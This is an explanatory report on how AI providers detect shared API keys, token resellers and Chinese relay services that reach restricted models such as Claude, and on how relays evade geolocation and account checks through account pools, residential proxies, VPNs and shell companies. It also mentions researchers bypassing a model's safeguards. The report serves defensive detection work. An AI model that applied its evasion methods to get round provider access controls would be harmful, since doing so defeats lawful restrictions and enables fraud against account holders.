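# How AI Providers Detect Shared Keys, Resellers and Relayed Access to Restricted Models

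## Restricted models and the trade in relayed access

Several of the largest AI companies decline to sell their models in certain countries, most notably China. Demand there has stayed high, and a trade has grown to meet it, mainly through relays. A relay is a server, usually in a country where the model is sold, that takes requests from its own customers and forwards them to the AI company under other accounts. Chinese developers call it a transfer station (中转站). The company bills what looks like an ordinary customer outside the restricted country, but the answer goes to someone it has decided not to serve. What the company can detect depends on what reaches its own servers, which in turn depends on how accounts and payments work.

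### Accounts, keys and tokens

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it, as Anthropic does with Claude, OpenAI with ChatGPT and Google with Gemini. To buy access, a customer opens an account with contact details and a means of payment, and the provider charges all usage to that account. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), written by a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, is one of the most detailed public accounts of the relay trade. It lists the basic hurdles at Anthropic: a phone number, an overseas credit card and a billing address that matches the card.

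A person can use an account through a website or an app, but a program needs an API key, a secret string that it sends with each request. (API stands for application programming interface, the channel through which one piece of software uses another.) The key identifies the account to bill but not the person using it, so anyone who has the string can use the model at the account holder's expense.

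Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Pay-per-use customers pay a listed price for every token sent and received, while subscribers pay a fixed monthly sum and may use the model up to a limit. The version of Anthropic's Max plan that resellers favour, for example, costs $200 a month. Using its whole allowance would cost far more than $200 at pay-per-use prices, and resellers exploit that difference.

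### Who restricts access

Each provider publishes a list of the countries and territories it supports, and everywhere else is an unsupported region for that provider. Google's list for the Gemini API omits mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia and Iran. Google directs people in unsupported regions to Vertex AI, the version it sells through its cloud business. Rules can also differ between a company's products. In March 2026 Google announced that it would open the Gemini web app to everyone in Hong Kong, according to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). People there may therefore be allowed to use the app but not the API.

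By September 2025, Anthropic was already refusing to serve companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and OpenAI does not offer its products in China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). That month, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries with majority owners in unsupported regions. It argued that firms controlled by authoritarian governments may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for photo identification.

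Enforcement varies widely among providers. Wired reported in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account by using a virtual private network (which sends their traffic through another country), a foreign phone number and an international card. Anthropic goes further and closes accounts it suspects people in China control, which is probably why most of the evidence about relays concerns Claude.

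The providers' contracts also limit what a customer in a supported country may do with an account. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid individuals to share logins or API keys, make an account available to anyone else, or resell the service. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern API keys, forbid customers to resell the service "except as expressly approved" or to train competing models. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bans reselling or leasing account access and buying, selling or transferring API keys.

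Yet both companies expressly let business customers build products on their models and offer those products to their own users. OpenAI's agreement also covers customers who pay through a reseller. Because middlemen are a normal part of this business, a provider cannot treat every account that serves third parties as a breach.

Governments can also restrict access to models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreign nationals access to either version (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The directive applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees,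 according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive followed a report describing how Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers and left its other models running. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the controls had been lifted.

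Country lists restrict customers by location and ownership, but this order restricted them by citizenship. It barred a German engineer working in Texas, for example, whom Anthropic's own rules would allow. Network addresses and billing records don't show a user's citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Without such controls, a provider can comply only by refusing everyone. People also found workarounds quickly, and Wired noted that Chinese social media filled with impressions of Fable 5 in the few days between its release and its suspension.

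### One request through a relay

Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants Claude's help with some code. The path below combines Qian's description with the one in Lenhard's (2026) *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*. Lenhard is a software engineer who came across the trade while working on an AI gateway, which is software that routes model requests through one point.

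1. The developer pays the relay in RMB through WeChat Pay or Alipay and receives a key that the relay itself has issued. The provider sees nothing of this.
2. The developer sets a coding tool to send its requests to the relay's address, then asks a question. The question and the code around it go to the relay's server abroad. The provider still sees nothing.
3. The relay's gateway software identifies the customer and picks a key from its account pool, the set of accounts among which it spreads its customers' requests.
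4. The relay forwards the request under the chosen key. Here the provider gets its first sight of the matter: a valid key, the account behind it with its registration and payment details, the network address of the relay's server, the time, the model requested, and the text of the request.
5. The provider runs the model, charges the account and returns the answer to the relay's server. It knows how many tokens it has supplied. It does not see where the answer goes next.
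6. The relay passes the answer on and deducts from the developer's balance the usage times a multiplier, the relay's own price factor. It can keep a copy of both question and answer.

The relay may send the developer's next question through a different account, then send another customer's question through the first one. The provider therefore has the content of the conversations, split among accounts that seem unrelated. But it can't see the customer's own network address, which it needs to apply its country rules, because the relay doesn't pass it on.

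The provider can see even less than this. When one business runs the pool and another runs the relay, the request makes an extra hop, and the provider sees only the last one. Some relays answer certain requests with a cheaper model from another company, so the original provider never sees those requests.

### The supply chain

Lenhard, who worked largely from a Chinese forum where operators discuss their methods, divides the trade into four layers. At the top, account merchants (号商) sell accounts registered in bulk, and card merchants (卡商) sell virtual payment cards that pass American and European billing checks. At this level Qian adds specialists who supply foreign phone numbers for sign-up, others who study the provider's software to learn when its detection has changed, and others who recruit people in lower-income countries to pass identity checks in person.

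The next layer is the account pools (账号池). A pool operator gathers dozens or hundreds of accounts, manages their credentials and usage limits, reroutes traffic when the provider flags an account, and sells access to them all through a single connection. Relays buy this access, wrap it in a Chinese-language product with billing, invoices and customer-support chat groups, and compete on price. Customers form the bottom layer, and some of them repackage the access and resell it on Taobao, the shopping site. In practice the layers overlap, and many operators run both a pool and a relay.

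Pools also draw on products that other companies build on the models. Lenhard found that much of the forum's activity centred on accounts at consumer coding tools of this kind. A customer-support chatbot with loose limits can also carry a relay's traffic. In both cases the provider receives the key of a legitimate software company, which may itself be a victim.

Some resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States and sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or with Amazon's cloud business, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which summarises a Korean newspaper's account of reporting by the American outlet The Information. These resellers have a registered company, a contract and a proper invoice, so a check on cards and phone numbers would find nothing wrong.

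Qian observes that the chain is durable because almost nobody operates all of it. When a provider bans one operator, the accounts above and the customers below remain, and a replacement can start within hours. 안 (2026) reports in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a Korean column on the trade, that separate businesses replace a banned account within 24 hours. A pool therefore loses one item of stock when a provider suspends an account, and it can price that loss in.

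### How relays undercut official prices

Qian puts the usual relay price at about 1 RMB for tokens that officially cost a dollar. At roughly seven RMB to the dollar, that is 14 cents, a discount of about 86 per cent. In June 2026, a month after Qian's figures were published, Lenhard reported median discounts of between 94.1 and 97.8 per cent at the ten cheapest of the 49 relays he tracks.

Lenhard misstates the effective rate for one package, which a price-comparison site listed as $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 RMB. He gives the rate as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", but 0.13 is the price in RMB of each dollar of usage. That is a little under two US cents, so a dollar spent on this package buys more than $50 of usage. The discount is therefore about 98 per cent, which agrees with the top of his table.

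Merchants can offer such prices because they have several sources of supply. Anthropic gives new accounts $5 of free credit, and some merchants register accounts in bulk to collect it many times. Others buy customers' unused quota or use corporate and educational discounts.

Splitting subscriptions probably matters more. A reseller buys one $200 Max plan and rations it among many people by the hour. As an invented example, suppose the full allowance would cost $2,000 at pay-per-use prices, and the reseller divides it among 20 buyers at $15 each. Each buyer gets $100 of usage at 85 per cent off, and the reseller makes $100, all without theft. The provider bears the loss because it set the flat price for one person who would leave much of the allowance unused.

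Other stock is obtained by fraud. Merchants open accounts with stolen cards, or use the service and then have the card company reverse the payment, so the usage costs next to nothing. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from fraud compared with the milder methods.

Relays also save money by cheating their customers. A customer who asks for Claude Opus, an expensive model, may get an answer from a smaller Claude model or a Chinese one under the Opus label. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 relays in a study that Qian cites. On a medical benchmark, access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent, against almost 84 per cent through Google's official API. Customers' bills can also rise because of caching. Providers charge much less for text that an account has sent recently and that is still in their cache. A relay that keeps switching accounts loses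 this discount and passes the full price on to customers, though outsiders can't easily tell whether it does so on purpose.

The most serious allegation, made by several Chinese developers, is that relays offer cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit by selling the customers' conversations. Every question and answer stays on the relay's server, and records of programmers working with a strong model are excellent training data for other models. Qian thinks only such sales can explain prices at a tenth or a twentieth of the official rate, but stolen cards would also explain them, because access bought with them is nearly free to the relay. In May 2026 she noted that systematic harvesting and sale of conversation logs remained unverified.

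According to the columnist 안, Anthropic later stated in a threat report of 10 September 2026 that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought users' conversations with Claude from outside data vendors, who had stored them as they passed through relay services. 안 discloses a business tie to MiniMax, which Anthropic also accuses in the report. The finding rests on the word of Anthropic, whose rules the trade breaks, and it concerns one buyer. It makes the sale of logs much more credible, but it does not show how many relays take part or how far the income subsidises their prices.

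### Sharing, resale, relaying and lawful gateways

Relays combine several practices that also occur separately. Key sharing means that several people use one account's key or login. It can happen without a sale or cross-border access, as when two colleagues share a password. Resale means that someone sells access obtained from a provider, and buyer and seller may both be in supported countries. Geographic relaying means that a person in an unsupported region reaches the service through a supported one, with or without payment. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, reportedly gave staff corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Some Chinese developers run their own private relays because they do not trust commercial ones with their data.

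| Arrangement | Several people behind one account? | Access sold on? | Crosses into an unsupported region? | Under the provider's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sharing | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Forbidden |
| Unapproved resale | Usually | Yes | Not necessarily | Forbidden |
| Geographic relaying | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes | Forbidden |
| Commercial transfer station | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
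| Company gateway for its own staff and accounts | Yes | No | No | Normal use |
| Approved aggregator | Yes | Yes | No, if it enforces the rules | Allowed by agreement |

The last two rows are the difficult cases. Almost every relay that Lenhard examined runs on one of two free gateway programs, one-api and new-api. Many companies use the same programs lawfully to put their own accounts behind a single connection, with team quotas and a record of spending. An aggregator such as OpenRouter sells many providers' models through one connection, but Qian contrasts it with the relays because it charges standard rates under transparent agreements.

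All of these can look alike to the provider, with many people's requests arriving from one server under one customer's keys. They differ in who owns the accounts, whether the provider has approved the resale, and where the end users are, but the requests themselves don't include this information. A detection method that relies only on many users sharing one address will therefore flag lawful gateways as well as relays.

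### Who buys, and how many

Most customers appear to be people who write software. Qian lists professors, students, employees of technology firms, independent developers and hobbyists, as well as companies that route internal work through a relay or build it into their own products. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told Wired that they preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code. Lenhard gives the motives as cheap tokens, getting around geographic limits, and distillation. Cheap tokens would also appeal to buyers in supported countries, so a provider that looked only for Chinese users could miss part of the resale trade.

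Larger firms also get access to restricted models, often without a relay. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that big technology companies and startups in China have used Claude despite the restrictions. Chang (2026) reports in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* that Ant Group and ByteDance have done so through overseas entities and cloud services. Some AI laboratories use the same infrastructure to obtain outputs for distillation. These laboratories are far fewer than ordinary developers, but each may account for a lot of traffic.

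Estimates of the trade's size are rough. The best-known figure comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which reports that six of about 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian District sell access to Claude and other American models. That figure comes from a single occupant of the building, and the district is full of universities and technology firms, so the ratio is not a sound basis for a citywide estimate. 안 cites the same outlet for a national total of thousands to tens of thousands of resellers, a wide range that shows how little anyone has measured. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives counts of relay servers from more than 10,800 to the 80,000 in its headline.

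None of these figures measures how much traffic the relays carry. Qian points to one indirect sign, that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Possible explanations include relays, the foreign offices of Chinese companies, and Singapore being a small, rich city with many programmers.

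## Signs that one account or key serves many people

Each account in a relay's pool is used by several unrelated people, and the provider can look for signs of this in the account's records. Lawful customers often produce the same signs. The usual sources are company gateways; build servers, which test code automatically whenever a programmer changes it; and coding agents, which let a model work through a long task by itself, sometimes overnight.

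The patterns below are what one would expect from the way relays work, not measured averages.

| What the provider measures | One person | A pool | Lawful customer with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in progress at the same moment | One or two, more with agents | Many | Company gateway, developer running several agents |
| Distance between sign-ins divided by the time between them | A speed that a plane can reach | Impossible speeds if buyers sign in directly, no movement behind a relay | Staff using a company VPN, programs in several data centres |
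| Number of devices | A few | Dozens, or only the relay's server | Build system that starts a fresh machine for each job |
| Languages and code projects | One or two languages, related projects | Many languages, unrelated projects | Software agency, translation firm, company gateway |
| Hours with any activity | Gaps for nights, meals and days off | Few gaps | Overnight agent, build server, staff in several countries |
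| Share of the quota used | Uneven, usually well below the limit | Close to the limit week after week | Developer whose agents run all the time |
| Reuse of cached context | Very high within a conversation | Low, with conversations that begin in the middle | Gateway that spreads requests over a company's own accounts |

### Sessions, places and devices

Streaming services most often fight sharing by capping simultaneous sessions. *Towards addressing unauthorized sharing of subscriptions* (Zhang and Challis, 2021) points out that such a cap gets in the way of families, while people who take turns never reach it. Coding agents make session counts even less reliable. In the Claude Code sessions behind *CacheWise* (2026), a study of how to serve coding agents efficiently, requests that followed an automated step were, at the median, 20 times as frequent as requests started by a user. A developer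 running six agents can keep six sessions busy while typing almost nothing. Counting typed messages would work better, because one person can't write two long messages at once.

The speed test is known as a velocity check. Digital Marketing Magazine explains that a login from somewhere new after eight hours may mean the user has travelled, but a login from another country after five minutes probably doesn't. The check catches people who share a password. Some people interviewed for *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of shared chatbot accounts, split the cost of an account they owned, and one described Gamsgo, a website where people form groups to share subscriptions. If the members of a group sign in from their own homes, the account appears in several cities at once. If they connect through a relay, every request comes from the relay's server, so the account appears to stay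 in one place.

Zhang and Challis, who work at Adobe, used device and location data to look for shared accounts in three months of American television streaming, covering 30.6 million accounts and about a billion sessions. Their method treats the place where an account is used most as its base. The account's sharing score, which runs from 0 to 1, rises when devices appear elsewhere but never at the base, and rises further when those places are more than 50 miles away. A threshold of 0.5 marked 6.45 per cent of accounts as shared, and a threshold of 0.05 marked 15.66 per cent. The most extreme account had 33,909 devices. The method counted a customer who had watched in many towns on a single device as a traveller. Zhang and Challis had no record of which accounts were really shared, so they could inspect individual cases but could not give an error rate.

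Their treatment of accounts with a single location matters most here, because a relay looks like one place with many users. For these accounts the score depends only on the number of devices, n. The published scores fit this rule when n is at least 20:

w = ln(n) / ln(20)

score = 2 / (1 + e^(1 − w)) − 1

An account with 72 devices scores 0.21, and one with 6,829 scores 0.75. An account would need about 540 devices to reach the 0.5 threshold. Zhang and Challis deliberately chose a generous scale as a first attempt to deal with faked locations. A subscription split among 20 buyers with one device each, all behind one server, would score zero, so a provider could not simply reuse the streaming industry's settings.

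### The mix of content

A relay has to pass on its customers' questions mostly intact, so the text still reflects their languages, subjects and code. One programmer's projects tend to share libraries and coding habits, unlike most projects by 20 strangers.

In the closest research, *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2014) tried to identify shared accounts from film ratings alone. They represented each film as a list of numbers and assumed that a person's rating is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that reflect the person's taste. Under this assumption, each person's ratings, plotted against those numbers, lie close to a flat surface, so the ratings from an account shared by two people lie close to two surfaces. The method classes an account as shared if two surfaces fit its ratings enough better than one to justify the extra complexity.

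In a test on a mix of single-user and shared accounts, the method could select a group containing about 70 per cent of the shared accounts, but 40 per cent of the group were single-user accounts. That proportion would be higher if shared accounts were rarer than in the test. Among about 54,000 Netflix accounts with at least 500 ratings each, the method identified 4,072 as shared, though this could not be confirmed from the Netflix data.

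Zhang and colleagues also tried to work out which person had given each rating. They did significantly better than chance for 41 per cent of real two-person households and for 88 per cent of artificial accounts made by joining two random Netflix users. The Netflix users' long rating histories probably helped, but strangers' tastes also differ more than those of people who live together. A pool is a group of strangers, so its content should be easier to separate by person than a family's, but a software agency with 20 unrelated clients would look much like a pool.

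### Hours of activity

Near-constant use is tempting evidence that several people share an account, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person uses an account in each working hour with probability 0.5, independently of other hours. Five such people, acting independently, all leave the same hour empty with probability 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. Over a 40-hour week, one person leaves about 20 hours empty and the five together leave about one. Flagging accounts with three or fewer empty hours would catch 96 per cent of the five-person accounts and about one in 100 million single-user accounts.

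The result depends mostly on the assumption that people are active independently of one another. People in one time zone eat lunch and take holidays at much the same times. Suppose that nobody works in a fifth of the hours and that each person is independently active with probability 0.625 in the rest, which keeps each person's average at 0.5. An account shared by five people is then idle in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^5 of the hours, or about 21 per cent, and the same rule catches only 2 per cent of such accounts.

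Agents cause the opposite error. If a single developer is again active half the time and has an agent that works through 90 per cent of the remaining hours, the account is inactive in 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent, of all hours. The rule flags 86 per cent of such developers. Counting only hours with typed messages would exclude much of the agent's activity, but scheduled jobs can also send ordinary text.

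### Quota and cached context

A reseller who splits a subscription earns more when its buyers use more of the allowance, whereas ordinary subscribers rarely get near the limit. In its July 2025 announcement of weekly limits, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic said it expected them to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers. The company told VentureBeat that it had seen account sharing and reselling. It told subscribers that some people were running Claude around the clock and that one user had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. Anthropic also said it wanted to enable continuous use, so a provider can't treat a used-up quota as proof of resale.

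Steady use may be a slightly better sign of sharing than heavy use. If one person's weekly use typically varies by 60 per cent around its average (an invented figure), the total for 20 independent people varies by 60/√20, or about 13 per cent. But an agent on a fixed schedule is just as steady.

Cached context gives a more specific clue. A coding tool resends the conversation history with every request, and most of that text is normally still in the provider's cache. Anthropic explains that on a normal turn in Claude Code, the whole previous request is reused and only the latest exchange is new. The reused part must match exactly from the beginning. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the default lifetime of a cache entry as five minutes, with an hour available at extra cost.

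*TraceLab* (2026) gives an idea of normal behaviour, based on about 4,300 coding sessions by 43 developers. The median request reused about 119,000 tokens of history and added 875 new ones, and the cache hit rate was 95.7 per cent. Most misses came after a person paused to read, think or type for longer than the cache lasted.

Suppose a relay sends each turn of a conversation to one of 20 accounts at random. The next turn has a one-in-20 chance of reaching the same account. Otherwise it reaches a different account, and the provider has to process the long conversation from scratch. A low cache hit rate alone proves little, because a user who returns after a long break also misses the cache. But that user's account has a record of the earlier turns, while the relay's account receives a conversation that is already under way. A developer who switches between a work account and a private one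 would occasionally leave the same pattern, and a company gateway that balances load over several accounts would do so all day.

A relay can avoid this by keeping each conversation on one account, and the discount for cached text gives it a reason to. But one account then holds whole conversations by different people, which makes their content easier to compare. The arrangement may also reduce customers' privacy. *KeyPooling* (2026) investigates where relays break down the separation between different customers' caches.

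### When the account holder is the victim

Account holders do not always know that others are using their access. The security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking for the use of someone else's large language model (LLM) through stolen credentials. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes attackers who broke into cloud accounts and ran Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models. Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 80 per cent of the prompts were in English and 10 per cent in Korean. The rest included Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese. One prompt, about a student project, indicated that its writer was at a university in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services. Sysdig believes that this person's prompts passed through a bot hosted outside the country, which suggests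 that relays also use stolen credentials.

Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day with Claude 2 models and over $100,000 a day with Claude 3 Opus, the most expensive Claude model at the time. These are potential losses, not typical bills, and today's models have different prices. Sysdig's annual threat report describes a real case in which a victim faced a $30,000 bill after three hours, a rate of $240,000 a day.

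To spot a stolen key, a provider should look for a sudden change in how the account is used. Some of the attackers switched on models that the owner had not enabled, and some turned off the logging of prompts. Lee and Kim (2026), in *You Are Not My Teammate*, measured broadly similar changes in the online game League of Legends, where players sometimes let a stronger player use their account to raise its rank. They described a player's style with 12 numbers, such as the variety of characters chosen and the share of the team's damage. They then scored each account by the distance between its last five matches and the 20 before them. Of 100 accounts, 15 scored above the threshold, which the researchers set at the bend in the distribution of scores.

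Lee and Kim tested the method by asking ten owners to change their style on purpose, and it caught eight. This doesn't show how accurately it detects real sharing, because the changes were staged and nobody knows how many of the 15 flagged accounts had a second player. They also warn that long-running misuse becomes part of the baseline and no longer stands out. An account that a merchant registered for resale may have no period of legitimate use to compare with, so the method suits stolen accounts better than pooled ones.

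A provider that finds a reseller will usually want to close the account. If the key was stolen, closing the account would shut down the victim's own products, so it makes more sense to disable the key, warn the owner and keep the records that show which charges came from the thief. A reseller who gets caught can also claim to be a victim. That claim is more credible if the owner's ordinary work continued alongside the suspicious traffic, and much less credible if the owner paid unusually large bills for months without complaint.

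### Short-lived credentials, caps and allowlists

An ordinary API key works until someone revokes it, so it is easy to copy and resell. Okta, which sells software that replaces such keys, considers them central to the grey market. In July 2026 it described a reseller called Poison Claude, which said it pooled accounts holding free cloud credit and charged 5 to 15 per cent of official prices. An exposed status page gave its customer count as 881.

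Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes an alternative to its older keys. The customer's program proves its identity with a signed token from the system it already runs on, such as Amazon's cloud. Anthropic checks the signature against rules the customer has set, then issues a short-lived access token tied to a named service account. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes an equivalent system, with an example token that lasts an hour. A thief who copies a token can use it only until it expires, though at $100,000 a day, an hour of use would still cost about $4,200. Both systems are optional, and Anthropic's older keys still work.

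Spending caps limit the loss from a stolen key. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which only notify the customer, from hard limits, which make requests fail once the month's spending reaches a set amount. Enforcement is not immediate, so the bill can slightly exceed the cap. A hard limit can also interrupt the customer's own service, and a thief may use up a large monthly budget in an afternoon. Anthropic offers spending limits for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account.

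Spending caps also help when nobody has stolen a key, such as when a relay sends its traffic through a company's public chatbot. Willison (2026) wrote that this risk made him wary of putting his own AI applications online, and that he wanted them to stop once they reached a dollar limit he had set for a given period.

An address allowlist can stop outsiders from using a leaked key. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* describes a control that lets a customer list up to 50 addresses or ranges. OpenAI then rejects API requests from anywhere else, even if the key is valid. Each rejection is also a strong sign that the key has leaked, or that someone has changed the company's network without updating the list. Allowlists suit servers with fixed addresses much better than laptops that move between home and office.

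Some of these controls also make lawful customers easier to recognise. A separate service account for each program distinguishes the build server's night-time requests from the staff's daytime ones. Anthropic issues a separate key to each person in a company who signs in to Claude Code, with an optional monthly spending limit, and the key stops working when that person leaves. The provider can then see 50 programmers as 50 separate users, whereas a single shared key would make them look like a pool. These controls don't stop a reseller who owns the account, because the reseller decides which addresses to allow, how high to set the cap and who receives the tokens.

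## Working out where a request comes from

Signs of sharing show at best that several people use an account, but country rules depend on where those people are. The provider's main evidence of their location is the IP address, a number sent with every request, which the network needs to deliver the answer.

### From address to country

Regional registries allocate IP addresses in blocks to internet companies, universities, cloud businesses and other network operators. Firms such as MaxMind sell databases that give one location for each range of addresses. The AI provider looks up the address of an incoming request and compares the country with its list of countries.

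These databases usually identify the right country but are much less accurate about the town. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four of them against 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using measurement devices and schools with known positions. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, where the devices in a single address range are often more than 100 km apart. In Asia, more than half of the locations were wrong by more than 100 km, though usually in the right country.

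The country errors tend to cluster. Two of the databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States, and other errors placed people in a neighbouring country, such as Germans in France. Similar errors on the border between Estonia and Russia could lock out customers a provider wants to serve. Nabi and colleagues also removed addresses that appeared at several schools, because these probably belonged to VPNs or shared equipment. Their figure of less than 1 per cent therefore applies to connections that nobody has rerouted.

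A provider can check where a database places an address by timing the machine's reply, as *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026) does for four databases. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a machine that replies within 10 milliseconds (ms) is at most 1,000 km away. If the database places an address in Tokyo and the machine replies to a server in Frankfurt within 10 ms, the entry is wrong. A slow reply proves little, because congestion and detours also cause delay. The check would help most with servers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) studied public test servers that network operators run, and the best database placed only 78.3 per cent of them in the right city.

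### Home, mobile or data centre

A provider looks up who owns an IP address to work out the type of network. A cloud company's address suggests a server, and a cable company's suggests a home. But many operators sell more than one kind of access. About a third of the observations that Nabi and colleagues collected came from operators with a balanced mix of fixed and mobile service, so the owner's name was not enough to determine the type of access. *Where's Waldo Library?* (2026) explains that most libraries and schools are also hard to identify because they lease addresses from an internet company and look like its other customers.

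Some proxy sellers exploit this method. *Monetizing the Last Mile* (Sean S., 2026), a post from the detection company Spur, describes "ISP proxies", which use addresses belonging to home internet companies but run on the seller's own infrastructure, often in data centres. Mistakes also happen when no one is trying to deceive. In *A First Look at User-Installed Residential Proxies From a Network Operator's Perspective*, Khan, Chiapponi and colleagues ran eight proxy programs on virtual computers in a university testbed, and several address databases classed the testbed as residential.

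How useful the network type is depends on the product. API requests normally come from data centres, because customers run their programs there. A consumer subscription that connects only from a data centre is more unusual, though a customer using a company VPN can produce the same pattern.

### What a relay hides

An IP address lookup gives the location of the machine that opened the connection. When a developer in Shanghai uses a relay in Singapore, the lookup correctly returns Singapore, because the relay's server opened the connection. A more accurate database would not reveal the developer's location. The provider may still receive other clues, such as the time zone that its own client software can read.

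People who connect without a relay can also hide their location. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) covers 35 paid services, nicknamed airports, that people in China use to reach foreign websites. About 92 per cent of the entry points were in mainland China, but an AI provider sees only where the traffic comes out, which was nearly always elsewhere, most often in Hong Kong, the United States, Japan, Taiwan or Singapore.

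Address checks still stop people who make no effort to hide, and sanctions regulators have penalised companies that collected address data and did not use it. A provider that has identified one relay can also use its address to look for other accounts behind the same server. Khan and colleagues note that websites often refuse logins from known data-centre or proxy addresses. This gives the operator of an account pool a reason to make its traffic appear to come from homes.

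### Residential proxies

A residential proxy service makes a request appear to come from a home or mobile connection. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. The customer sends traffic to the service's gateway server, which passes it to a device in someone's home or on a mobile network. That device, known as the exit, then contacts the website. Most services let the customer choose the exit's country, so the country that an AI provider looks up may be one the sender chose.

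Sundvall and Brunsdon, of the security company Infoblox, contrast residential proxies with commercial VPNs. A website can usually tell that VPN traffic is masked, even if it can't identify the user, but traffic from a residential proxy looks like the household's own.

Some households take part knowingly. Khan and colleagues shared their connection through the eight programs for up to seven and a half months, carried 368 GB of other people's traffic and earned $53.54. Many other households don't know they are taking part. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) lists cheap streaming boxes, phone and television apps, browser extensions and pirated games among the products that carry proxy software. In *The uncomfortable truth behind 10 million Popa proxy requests*, Qurium reports that most of the streaming apps it tested from one proxy network showed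 no meaningful request for consent.

Residential proxy networks are large, but sellers exaggerate their size. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* reports 53 million exits in 55 days in early 2026, about a fifth of which also contacted servers that Bitsight uses to track malware. According to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*, the Chinese service IPIDEA advertised nearly 900,000 proxies in Australia and almost 150,000 in New Zealand, but a researcher saw 50,902 of its addresses across both countries in a week. Sellers also share addresses. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* found that competing services also offered about nine in ten of IPIDEA's.

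These measurements mostly concern web scraping, fraud and hacking, so they don't show how much relay traffic to AI companies leaves through private homes.

### Lists and infiltration

The simplest defence is to buy a list of known proxy addresses from a company that tracks proxy services. These lists are good but incomplete. Spur's list covered seven of the eight services that Khan and colleagues studied.

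Lists also go out of date quickly. *Residential Proxy Detection*, by Barnes and Vezich Tamayo, cites a study of Chinese services in which 91 per cent of proxies lasted less than ten days. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, and its allies have warned about a related problem, the networks of hijacked home and office devices used by hackers linked to China. These networks change so often that a detailed list of them is of little use. A provider therefore needs to know when a vendor last saw an address acting as an exit.

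Infiltration produces fresher evidence. Researchers buy access to a proxy service and send marked requests through it to their own web server, which records the address each request arrives from. That address must be an exit. In a 2019 study that Khan and colleagues describe, Mi and colleagues sent about 62 million such requests through five services and collected more than 6.1 million residential addresses. A provider could do the same and would know exactly when it saw each address. The method misses any exit that the service never assigns to the researchers, and it covers only services they have found and paid for.

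### Flow records and "Exit Signs"

An exit has to keep a connection open to its proxy service to receive requests to relay. The website can't see this connection, but the household's internet company or the university's network operator can. Operators commonly keep flow records, which list each connection's two addresses, time and amount of data, but not its content. An operator that knows the addresses of the proxy services' servers can search these records for devices that contact them.

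The most thorough attempt so far is *Exit Signs*, published on 4 December 2026 by a team including van Rijswijk-Deij. The team took apart the programs that people install to share their connection with 17 proxy services, to learn how exits find the backhaul servers that send them traffic. Ten of the services assign a backhaul server when an exit asks for one, and five of these do so only if the program is logged in. Ten of the 17 use different servers for different regions.

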